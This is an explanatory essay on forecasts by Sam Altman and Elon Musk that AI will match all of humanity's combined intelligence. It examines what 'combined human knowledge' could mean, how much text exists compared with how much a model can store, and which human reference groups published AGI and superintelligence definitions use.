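# AI and combined human knowledge: what it would mean to match it, and how to measure it

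## The forecasts and the terms they use

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict when a machine will match a person, either in general or in some profession. Since 2024 a few heads of AI companies have made a larger claim, that AI will match all of humanity together. One of them is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, he wrote that in ten years anyone "should be able to marshall the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025".

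The words "should be able to" can express a prediction, as when an engineer says a bridge should be able to carry forty tonnes, or an aim, as when a campaigner says every child should be able to read. Commentators disagree about which Altman meant. Product Geeks' *Sam Altman* presents his sentence as something he "predicts", while The Decoder's *Unlimited genius for all* presents it as his "goal". The context slightly favours the aim, because the sentence ends a passage on sharing the benefits of AI, shortly after Altman floats a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of it. But in the same post he also forecasts, with a "perhaps", that within a decade everyone will be capable of "accomplishing more than the most impactful person can today", and people seldom put a year on an aim they think is out of reach. The choice matters because an aim cannot turn out false, so anyone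 who wants to check the sentence in 2035 has to read it as a prediction.

A year later, Altman made a different claim in a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said that OpenAI might be a couple of years away from early versions of "true superintelligence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). If that was right, he said, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centers" than outside by the end of 2028. (Data centres are large buildings full of computers that run AI.) He called the statement extraordinary and added that "we could be wrong". He repeated the forecast at an investment summit in Washington that March. In *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Lichtenberg (2026) paraphrased that version as cognitive capacity inside data centres overtaking human capacity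 outside them.

Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, wrote on X that "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 ..." Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Could Surpass All Human Intelligence Within Five Years* dates the post to 21 June 2026. Musk was replying to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had argued that the number of people and the tools they have limit human genius; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* reprints the exchange. A month later, Musk told The Economist that AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript of the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

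### What separates the forecasts

These claims sound alike, but one could turn out true and another false. They differ in what quantity they compare, which AI systems they count, and which people they count as humanity.

| Forecast | Quantity | Who holds it | Which humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2025, for 2035 | Intellectual capacity | Any one person | Everyone in 2025 |
| Altman, February 2025, for about 2035 | Accomplishment | Each person on Earth | The single most impactful person of 2025 |
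| Altman, February 2026, for the end of 2028 | Intellectual capacity | All data centres together | Everyone outside data centres at the end of 2028 |
| Musk, June 2026, for 2030 or 2031 | Intelligence | "AI", with no system or owner specified | All humans, probably those alive at the time |

Neither Altman nor Musk gives a unit for the quantity, and they could mean at least four things: knowledge, intelligence, capacity for work, or accomplishment. Combined human knowledge is what all people know between them, including what would follow if they pooled it. Intelligence, in a narrower sense, is the ability to solve problems one has not met before. Capacity for work is how much thinking gets done in a day. Accomplishment is whatever the thinking changes in the world. It is easy to have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a library contains a great deal of knowledge but no intelligence,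 and a brilliant prisoner may accomplish very little.

Altman's post suggests that he means capacity for work. He describes a future AI software engineer that can do most of what someone with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and wouldn't have the biggest new ideas. He then imagines a thousand or a million of them, and the same in every field of knowledge work. Such a workforce could do more hours of work than all of humanity and still miss an idea that one great scientist would have had.

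Musk's "sum" probably refers to a total as well, since Diamandis had been writing about the number of minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk's quantity in 2024 was "sentient compute", which is no easier to measure. One X user, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, replied that the intelligence of all mammals might add up to more than that of all humans, but that the comparison would be "possibly true but meaningless". The objection is a good one, because no number of mice could do a physicist's work. A total is informative only if the parts can work together on one problem, or if the job divides into many small ones.

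In the Economist interview, Musk followed his claim about the sum with one about individual tasks, that there "won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans" except perhaps being human. Neither claim implies the other. AI could exceed humanity in total and still be worse than a good plumber or novelist at particular tasks. A single machine that beat every person at every task would still do less in a day than eight billion people.

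Accomplishment is further away still, because it depends on money, permission and other people's cooperation as well as on thought. Altman sometimes shifts to a looser notion of power. In a follow-up essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that ChatGPT is "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", citing the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it every day. That is a measure of reach, and a widely used calendar app would also score well on it.

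Who holds the capacity makes the largest difference to how much AI a forecast requires. Altman's 2028 forecast needs one humanity's worth, spread across all the world's data centres and their customers. His 2035 sentence gives that much to anyone, so if all eight billion people used it at the same moment, the world would need eight billion times as much. Altman may have meant only that any given person could use that much when they needed it, provided everyone did not do so at once, but he did not say. Musk's post does not specify who holds the capacity. It would be true if one company ran a single enormous system or if a million companies ran small, unconnected ones.

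Only the 2035 sentence gives a reference date, the year at which people's knowledge and tools are frozen for the comparison. Without one, the standard for matching humanity keeps changing, because although the number of people will change by only a few per cent between 2025 and 2031, their knowledge and tools will change a lot, partly because of AI. A theorem that an AI system proves in 2026 is part of human knowledge by 2028 if mathematicians have absorbed it. A comparison in 2028 also needs a rule for whether a chemist who works with an AI assistant counts as inside or outside the data centre. Musk's most recent version, from a podcast published on 1 December 2026, gives no date and is not limited to the present population. According to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, he expects digital intelligence to exceed all of humanity by several factors of ten,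 and thinks that even trillions of people could not compete.

### Basic terms

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models or are developed from them. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Running the finished model to get output is called inference.

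Training gives a model its abilities, and inference determines how much use the world gets from them, since a developer can run many copies of one model at once. Forecasts about total capacity are therefore largely forecasts about inference. But inference now also has more effect on what a model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers now let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science. The same computers can therefore run more copies, or let fewer copies think for longer.

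Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that hardware carries out. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They estimate that each year computing per dollar multiplies by about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They stress that each factor is uncertain and place their figure at the lower end of published estimates. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough in principle to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one running today, which is more than the number of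 people alive.

That rate gives a rough estimate of how far apart Altman's two forecasts are. If data centres just match the world's eight billion people at the end of 2028, and their capacity then grows tenfold a year, seven years later it would equal 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 8 × 10¹⁶ people. Split equally among eight billion users, that is about ten million human-equivalents each, where a human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one person's work on some stated set of tasks. Ten million is about 1/800 of the world's population in 2025, so on these numbers the 2035 forecast holds only if no more than one person in 800 at a time uses capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025. The calculation favours the forecast by assigning all the compute to users and none to training new models or to research. It also treats capacity as proportional to compute, which is reasonable for the number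 of copies but doubtful for their quality, since by Altman's own rule of thumb a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Once the leading models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Such a benchmark also lacks the harder problems needed to compare a model with all of humanity.

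Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the term with the most rival definitions. Altman, who calls it "weakly defined", uses it for a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects other definitions from the forecasting literature. High-level machine intelligence, a term common in surveys of experts, means a system that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Top-expert-dominating AI must match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Many years could separate the two, so a date for "AGI" means little unless we know which one the forecaster meant. From here on, AGI means only a system about as capable as a single person on most cognitive tasks.

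Even a comparison with one person depends on which person is chosen. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point, and because humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. On this view the phrase is a sociological comparison. That seems right about definitions, but it is less of a problem for measurement, because a sociological comparison works well once somebody specifies which people it includes. Forecasts about all of humanity avoid the choice of a representative person, but they need a rule for combining individuals into a total, and neither Altman nor Musk has given one.

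Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on nearly all tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the term in much this sense. In New Delhi, Altman set a lower standard, at least as an illustration, by comparing superintelligence with outstanding individuals. He said that at some point in its development it would run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. Neither standard requires a system to match all humans combined, so the arrival of ASI would not by itself settle any of the forecasts in the table.

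### AI in December 2026

Current systems do original work at the edge of several fields. Genewein and colleagues list two mathematical results among those from 2026. One is a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside push, can blow up, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in a finite time. The other is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean. In software, AI moved Bun, a project of about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another run, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user of a machine take control of it, confirmed them and drafted the repairs. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents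 could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. That estimate measures reliable performance and the software results are best efforts, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them gives some idea of the pace of progress.

Genewein and colleagues describe results of this kind as achievable only with a great deal of money and computing power, so for now the results are far from available to "anyone".

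Abilities also remain uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems failed at some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's forecasts, wrote in September 2026 that there were still "a zillion things" that smart people can usually do and machines struggle with, such as not making things up. These gaps are strong evidence against Musk's remark that AI will do everything better than humans, but much weaker evidence against a claim about totals. A large enough advantage in mathematics and programming could outweigh many weaknesses elsewhere, though no one knows how to weigh them against each other.

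Access is also uneven. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth did.

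## What combined human knowledge contains

Before adding up what eight billion people know, we have to decide what counts. "Combined human knowledge" has at least four reasonable meanings, and an AI system could match humanity on one while falling far short on another.

| Reading | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded knowledge | Everything in writing, data, images or any other record | A 1950 soil survey that nobody alive has read |
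| Held knowledge | Everything that at least one living person knows | Which stair creaks in a particular house |
| Distributed knowledge | All held knowledge, plus everything that follows from it | A treatment nobody has thought of, because two groups of doctors each know half the reason for it |
| Joint capability | Whatever people can do together through institutions and tools | Building an airliner |

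Recorded and held knowledge overlap, but neither contains the other. Distributed knowledge contains held knowledge by definition. Joint capability is different in kind, because a company can build an airliner that no one employee could fully explain. It can also build a bad one because the engineer who knew about a fault never spoke to the person who approved the design. Altman's "intellectual capacity" is probably closest to joint capability, while scores on expert exams mostly measure recorded knowledge.

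### What people would know if they pooled it

Logicians have precisely defined the difference between held and distributed knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a paper about networks of computers, gives each its own symbol. S_G φ means that someone in the group G knows the fact φ. D_G φ means that a person who knew everything each member of G knows would know φ. If someone in the group knows a fact, the group has distributed knowledge of it, but a group can also have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows.

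Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi give a two-person example in *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of their 1995 textbook. Alice knows that Bob is in love with either Carol or Susan. Charlie knows that Bob is not in love with Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but together they could work out that it is Susan.

The usual way to make this precise is to list the ways the world might be. A person knows a fact if it is true in every possibility that their information leaves open. Suppose Bob might love Carol, Susan or a third woman, Diane. Alice's information leaves open {Carol, Susan}, and Charlie's leaves open {Susan, Diane}. Pooling keeps only the possibilities on both lists:

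{Carol, Susan} ∩ {Susan, Diane} = {Susan}

Each new member of the group can shorten the list of possible answers but never lengthen it. With billions of members, the list might shrink to a single answer for many questions that no individual can settle.

This model assumes that people draw every logical consequence of what they know, which Fagin and his co-authors say is not reasonable in general. Under this assumption, distributed knowledge includes every theorem that follows from the axioms mathematicians accept, even those with proofs too long for anyone to find. If that were the standard for AI, neither an AI system nor humanity could meet it. A usable forecast would have to limit how much reasoning it counts, for example to what an organised group could work out in a year with the tools available on the reference date.

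Halpern and Moses also count only true things as known. But people hold beliefs that contradict each other, and if we pooled everyone's beliefs without checking them, standard logic would let us derive any statement from the contradictions. Someone first has to decide whose beliefs to trust, and on many questions that takes most of the effort.

A case from medicine shows the gap between held and distributed knowledge. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared articles on fish oil with articles on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, he noticed that Raynaud's patients tend to have thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clump together easily, and that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces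 both problems. So he proposed that fish oil might help these patients. According to *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989), nobody had suggested this before. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists others, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

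*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial by researchers at Albany Medical College that compared fish oil with an olive-oil placebo in 32 patients. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit.

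Swanson took the trial as support for his method, which seems fair, although the trial was small. But his hypothesis was not distributed knowledge in the strict sense, because the facts about blood don't imply that fish oil relieves Raynaud's. For patients with the secondary form, it apparently did not. Pooling the two literatures produced a good guess, but a trial was needed to find out which patients fish oil helped.

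Good guesses are also hard to tell from bad ones. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated search for topics connected to Raynaud's. When the program ranked topics by how many intermediate links they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th. When it used a more refined statistical measure, fish oil came 1,512th. Magnesium ranked higher for migraine, at 166th and 458th on the same two measures. The lists included connections that doctors already knew about, so finding the new ones would be somewhat easier than the ranks suggest, but it would still be impractical to run a thousand clinical trials to find one treatment that works.

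Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed to explicit knowledge "fact discovery". A language model trained on both literatures should have an advantage at this, because Swanson's main obstacle was that hardly anyone read both. It still has to judge well which combinations are promising, and someone still has to test many of them by experiment.

### Knowledge that is in no record

Unlike Swanson's material, most of what people tell each other is not in print. An inventory on the blog Educating Silicon puts all human communication at about 115 trillion words a day, or 14,000 for each person on Earth. Almost all of that is speech, and most of it is never recorded. Much of it is small talk, but some is knowledge that people never write down. Two classic arguments explain why.

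In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an attack on central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out that an economy runs on more than scientific knowledge. It also relies on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, whose skills a firm could use better, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has. Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey it to a planner, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. The planner also doesn't know how much one goal matters to each person compared with another.

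Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly, which complicates any comparison with a fixed reference date. Hardly anyone in 2035 will need to know which ships had spare room on a given day in 2025. To match the people of 2025 in any useful sense, an AI system in 2035 would need the equivalent knowledge about 2035. A forecast should therefore probably compare the system with people who have the general knowledge and tools of 2025 but can observe the world on the day of the test.

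Hayek's solution to the planner's problem, the price system, is a good example of joint capability. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to something else, although almost none of them know what happened and nobody sees the whole market. Prices make matching humanity easier in one respect, because an AI system that buys and sells can respond to them as people do. It could therefore have great joint capability without first collecting all the local knowledge that prices reflect.

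According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), logicians until recently concentrated almost entirely on knowledge of facts, so the standard definition of distributed knowledge leaves out skills, or knowing how to do things. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought skills involved the knowledge that is hardest to record. He called this tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how and may be entirely wrong about how they do it.

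He thought the same was true of much expert work. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to see patients to learn to recognise them. A specialist in insects needs years of practice to classify new specimens. Ordinary people recognise faces without being able to list the features they use. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

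Polanyi accepted that researchers can study a skill and write down part of how it works. But he argued that people knew how to swim before anyone had analysed the movements, and that a learner who has mastered each movement separately still has to discover how to coordinate them. A teacher's instructions work only because the pupil fills in what they leave out.

Machine learning weakens the argument that tacit knowledge limits AI. Polanyi showed that experts often can't state the rule they follow, but a neural network can learn without the rule if it has enough examples of experts getting it right, or enough practice with feedback. Computers now routinely recognise faces, although no programmer wrote down what makes a face familiar. Tacit knowledge is hard for AI to acquire mainly where nobody has recorded the skill in use and where practice is slow, dangerous or expensive. These obstacles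 are more common in nursing and plumbing than in chess.

AI developers have several ways to reach knowledge that isn't in public records. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold text on the order of a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. They doubt that developers will be able to use most of it, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies own different parts of it. Users can let an AI assistant read their own files, but then each user's assistant knows different things, and that knowledge still has to be pooled.

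AI systems could also learn from sensors, conversations with users and their own experiments. Villalobos and colleagues think this will probably become necessary for AI to surpass human knowledge of the real world. This partly answers Hayek, because a system connected to a port's cameras and booking records could detect the half-empty ship. It doesn't help when people don't want to share what they know, or don't know what they want until they have to choose.

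Some forecasters avoid these difficulties by leaving out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that this exclusion is a judgement about which tasks are valuable, not a technical detail. They contrast it with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. The machine would need both Hayek's kind of knowledge, such as where this family keeps the filters, and Polanyi's, such as how to pour. A forecaster may reasonably exclude all that, but what remains would not be "everything humanity knows".

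### How much text there is, and how much a model can store

Recorded knowledge is the easiest of the four to count. Villalobos and colleagues start from Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they allow for uncertainty in each number, their median estimate for 2024 is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

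The most commonly quoted figure is lower. Epoch AI's summary *Will we run out of data?* gives about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text that is too poor to train on and counts the rest more than once, because developers can train a model on the same text several times. It is therefore a good measure of available training material, but only a rough measure of how much people have written.

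To compare this with what a model can hold, we need to know how much it stores in each parameter, which is one of the adjustable numbers that training sets. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by having stored it. There were 2,048 possible tokens, which means that each carried 11 bits of information (2¹¹ = 2,048) and a string of 64 tokens carried 704. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to describe the strings with the model's help, and subtracted that from the total:

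bits stored = bits in the strings − bits needed to describe them using the model

As the number of strings grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The table compares this with the sizes of several bodies of text, assuming 4 bytes per token.

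| What is stored | Tokens | Gigabytes | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion parameters | – | 450 | Morris and colleagues |
| All academic articles | 1 trillion | 4,000 | Educating Silicon |
| All books | 21 trillion | 84,000 | Educating Silicon |
| Facebook posts | 140 trillion | 560,000 | Educating Silicon |
| Usable public text | 300 trillion | 1,200,000 | Epoch AI |
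| The indexed web | 510 trillion | 2,000,000 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| All stored email | 1,200 trillion | 4,800,000 | Educating Silicon |

The usable public text is about 2,700 times larger than the model's capacity. Ordinary writing is full of predictable words, so good software can compress it perhaps tenfold, but the text would still be about 270 times too large. All the academic articles ever written, compressed the same way, would come to about 400 gigabytes and might just fit into a trillion parameters if the model stored nothing else.

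The 450-gigabyte estimate is uncertain. The models in the random-string experiment had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Results also depend on the set-up. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter, which would give 250 gigabytes, and a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits, which would give 100 gigabytes. At any of these capacities, a trillion-parameter model could not hold the whole public record word for word.

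A model therefore keeps a compressed selection of its training data. It may have learned the main ideas of a field and still be unable to give the third entry in a table in a 1974 report. For that it needs a search tool, as a scholar needs a library. A forecaster's claim that AI matches recorded knowledge should cover the model together with its tools and any archives it can open, and the people it is compared with should have their libraries too.

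### Why bits are a poor measure of knowledge

We can't compare humanity's knowledge with a machine's by counting bits, because the count includes useless information. The models in the random-string experiment stored as much information as they could, and none of it was useful.

Useful knowledge often takes up less room than the facts it replaces. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. The model could store the digits, or it could learn to multiply and work out that answer and many others. When they trained models on real text, the models stored less about particular passages and began to learn general patterns once there was too much text to memorise, so a model may memorise less as it comes to understand more.

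Counts of text overstate knowledge because they rise whenever somebody repeats something. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon reports that removing all duplicates would leave only 3 or 4 trillion. Length also has little to do with importance. Facebook's posts contain about 140 times as much text as all academic articles, while the answer to whether a drug works may take only one bit.

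A deeper problem with measuring distributed knowledge in bits is that the count barely distinguishes what people know from what they could deduce from it, even though the deduction may take centuries of work. Morris and colleagues base their measure on Kolmogorov complexity, which defines the information in a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this standard, the fact that a theorem is true adds almost no information to the axioms, because a short program could search through every possible proof until it found the right one. The program would be short even if the search took longer than the age of the universe.

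## Which group of humans AI is compared with

Counting bits works badly, so researchers mostly compare AI with people by giving both the same tasks and scoring the results. They still have to choose which people to test. An AI system may outscore most adults at chemistry but no chemists, and even a system that outscores every individual chemist may score below a university department.

### Six possible bars

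In roughly rising order, the AI might have to beat:

- the median person, whose score half of people reach or exceed
- the best all-rounder, the one person with the highest average over all the tasks
- the best person at each task, who may be somebody different every time
- a pooled crowd, whose members answer separately before someone averages the answers or counts votes
- an organised group of experts, who divide up the work and build on each other's results
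- the best group that all humanity could form for the task

Two of these bars need a precise definition. Let s(i, t) be the score of person i on task t. The individual bar is the highest score of any one person:

I(t) = max s(i, t), over all people i

The group bar is the highest score over all groups g and all ways o of organising them:

G(t) = max s(g, o, t), over all g and o

A group can have a single member, so G(t) is never lower than I(t). The best group depends on the task. It would be one grandmaster for a chess match and thousands of people for building a particle accelerator.

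To see how much the choice of standard matters, suppose the only people in the world are a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer. Each scores 9 out of 10 in their own field and 2 in each of the others.

| | Chemistry | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Programmer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.3 |
| AI | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The AI scores 8 on every task, four times the median of 2, and its average is nearly twice as high as anyone else's. But the individual bar is 9 on all three tasks, so someone scores higher than the AI on each one, and the lawyer is still the better choice for a contract.

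A patent application for a drug-design program takes all three skills and is only as good as its weakest part. Each person alone scores 2 and the AI scores 8, so it easily beats each of them. If the three people work together perfectly, they score 9 and beat the AI. If even their best teamwork involves misunderstandings that lower their score by two points, they score 7 and the AI wins. A system with many skills therefore has its best chance against specialists on work that combines fields, where people lose time and accuracy explaining things to each other.

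The pooled crowd can rank higher or lower among these groups, depending on the question. If a hundred people guess the length of a bridge and each is wrong by about 10 metres in a random direction, their average will be wrong by only about 1 metre (10/√100), which is better than most of them would do alone. But if our three people vote on a chemistry question, the lawyer and the programmer can outvote the chemist. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares.

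### Where the published definitions stand

The best-known scale of this kind comes from DeepMind researchers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by the share of people they outperform on most cognitive tasks. (This Morris is not the one who measured how much models memorise.) An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The top two levels, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), are "Virtuoso", which starts at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", which means outperforming 100% of humans.

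Above the lowest level, these percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. To grade a system's written English, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a much higher standard for rare skills. If one adult in a thousand can do a task at all, the median of those who can is better than 99.95% of adults. In the three-person world, the chemist is the only one with any skill in chemistry, so the AI would fall below the median skilled adult in all three fields and rank only as Emerging, even though it has by far the highest average. The next section covers a scale based on the whole world's population, which treats rare skills differently.

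Morris and colleagues also match other definitions of AGI to their levels. They equate Virtuoso with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Competent fits several other definitions, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI used a definition that corresponds to Emerging. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what the systems can do.

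*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a level a little above the median adult. Its test covers ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, each weighted 10%. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

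"A Definition of AGI" expressly excludes "a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills". A system that scored 100% would therefore have matched one educated person, which is little evidence for or against Altman's or Musk's forecasts. A low score wouldn't refute them either, because a system can fail to meet a low standard on some tasks and still meet a high one on others. For example, a system that forgets each conversation as soon as it ends could still solve a problem that no research group has solved.

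A later DeepMind proposal shows how difficult the individual bar is to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give people and AI the same instructions and tools. The strongest result they discuss in detail is a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their mental faculties. Hardly anyone could match that, although the best person in each faculty could still beat the system. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 10²⁰ would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real proportion would be higher, but still very small.

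Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test, equalling or beating the highest score in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A sample is also unlikely to include the best performers. If we picked 1,000 people at random from the world's eight billion, the chance of including the best person at a given task would be one in eight million. To find the best individual performance, researchers have to look for champions, for example through competitions and prizes.

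One well-known definition has no human reference group at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all tasks μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, so a task with a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

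Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "non-anthropocentric", but acknowledge that it is hard to turn into a practical test because a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The dispute matters for comparisons with humanity because a realistic simulation of a hospital would take a very long program, so running a hospital well would count for almost nothing. The formula could in principle score a committee as easily as a person, so it provides a scale on which to mark the human bars but gives no reason to choose one of them.

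The formula adds up performance over many tasks, so an agent can score well even if someone does better at some of them. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, rules this out by requiring a superhuman AI to beat a human player at some game and never do worse than that player at any other. The AI in the example would fail this test if it were compared with each specialist in turn.

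Definitions of superintelligence have moved from the individual bar towards the group bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the individual bar, with a margin, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. G(t) avoids this difficulty because humanity can choose one good speaker to represent it.

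In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a collective form of superintelligence. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, this is a system of many smaller intellects whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system. If firms, countries and humanity as a whole count as cognitive systems, this bar is higher than G(t). *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can.

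| Bar | Definitions that come closest |
|---|---|
| Median person, or a little above | AGI in Genewein and colleagues and in Hendrycks and colleagues; for common skills, "Competent" in Morris and colleagues |
| Best all-rounder | None exactly; the 99th-percentile profile in Burnell and colleagues describes a very strong all-rounder, but not necessarily the best |
| Best person at each task | "Superhuman" in Morris and colleagues; superintelligence in Bostrom |
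| Pooled crowd | None |
| Organised group of experts | ASI in Genewein and colleagues |
| Best group from all humanity | *Collective superintelligence*; superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* |

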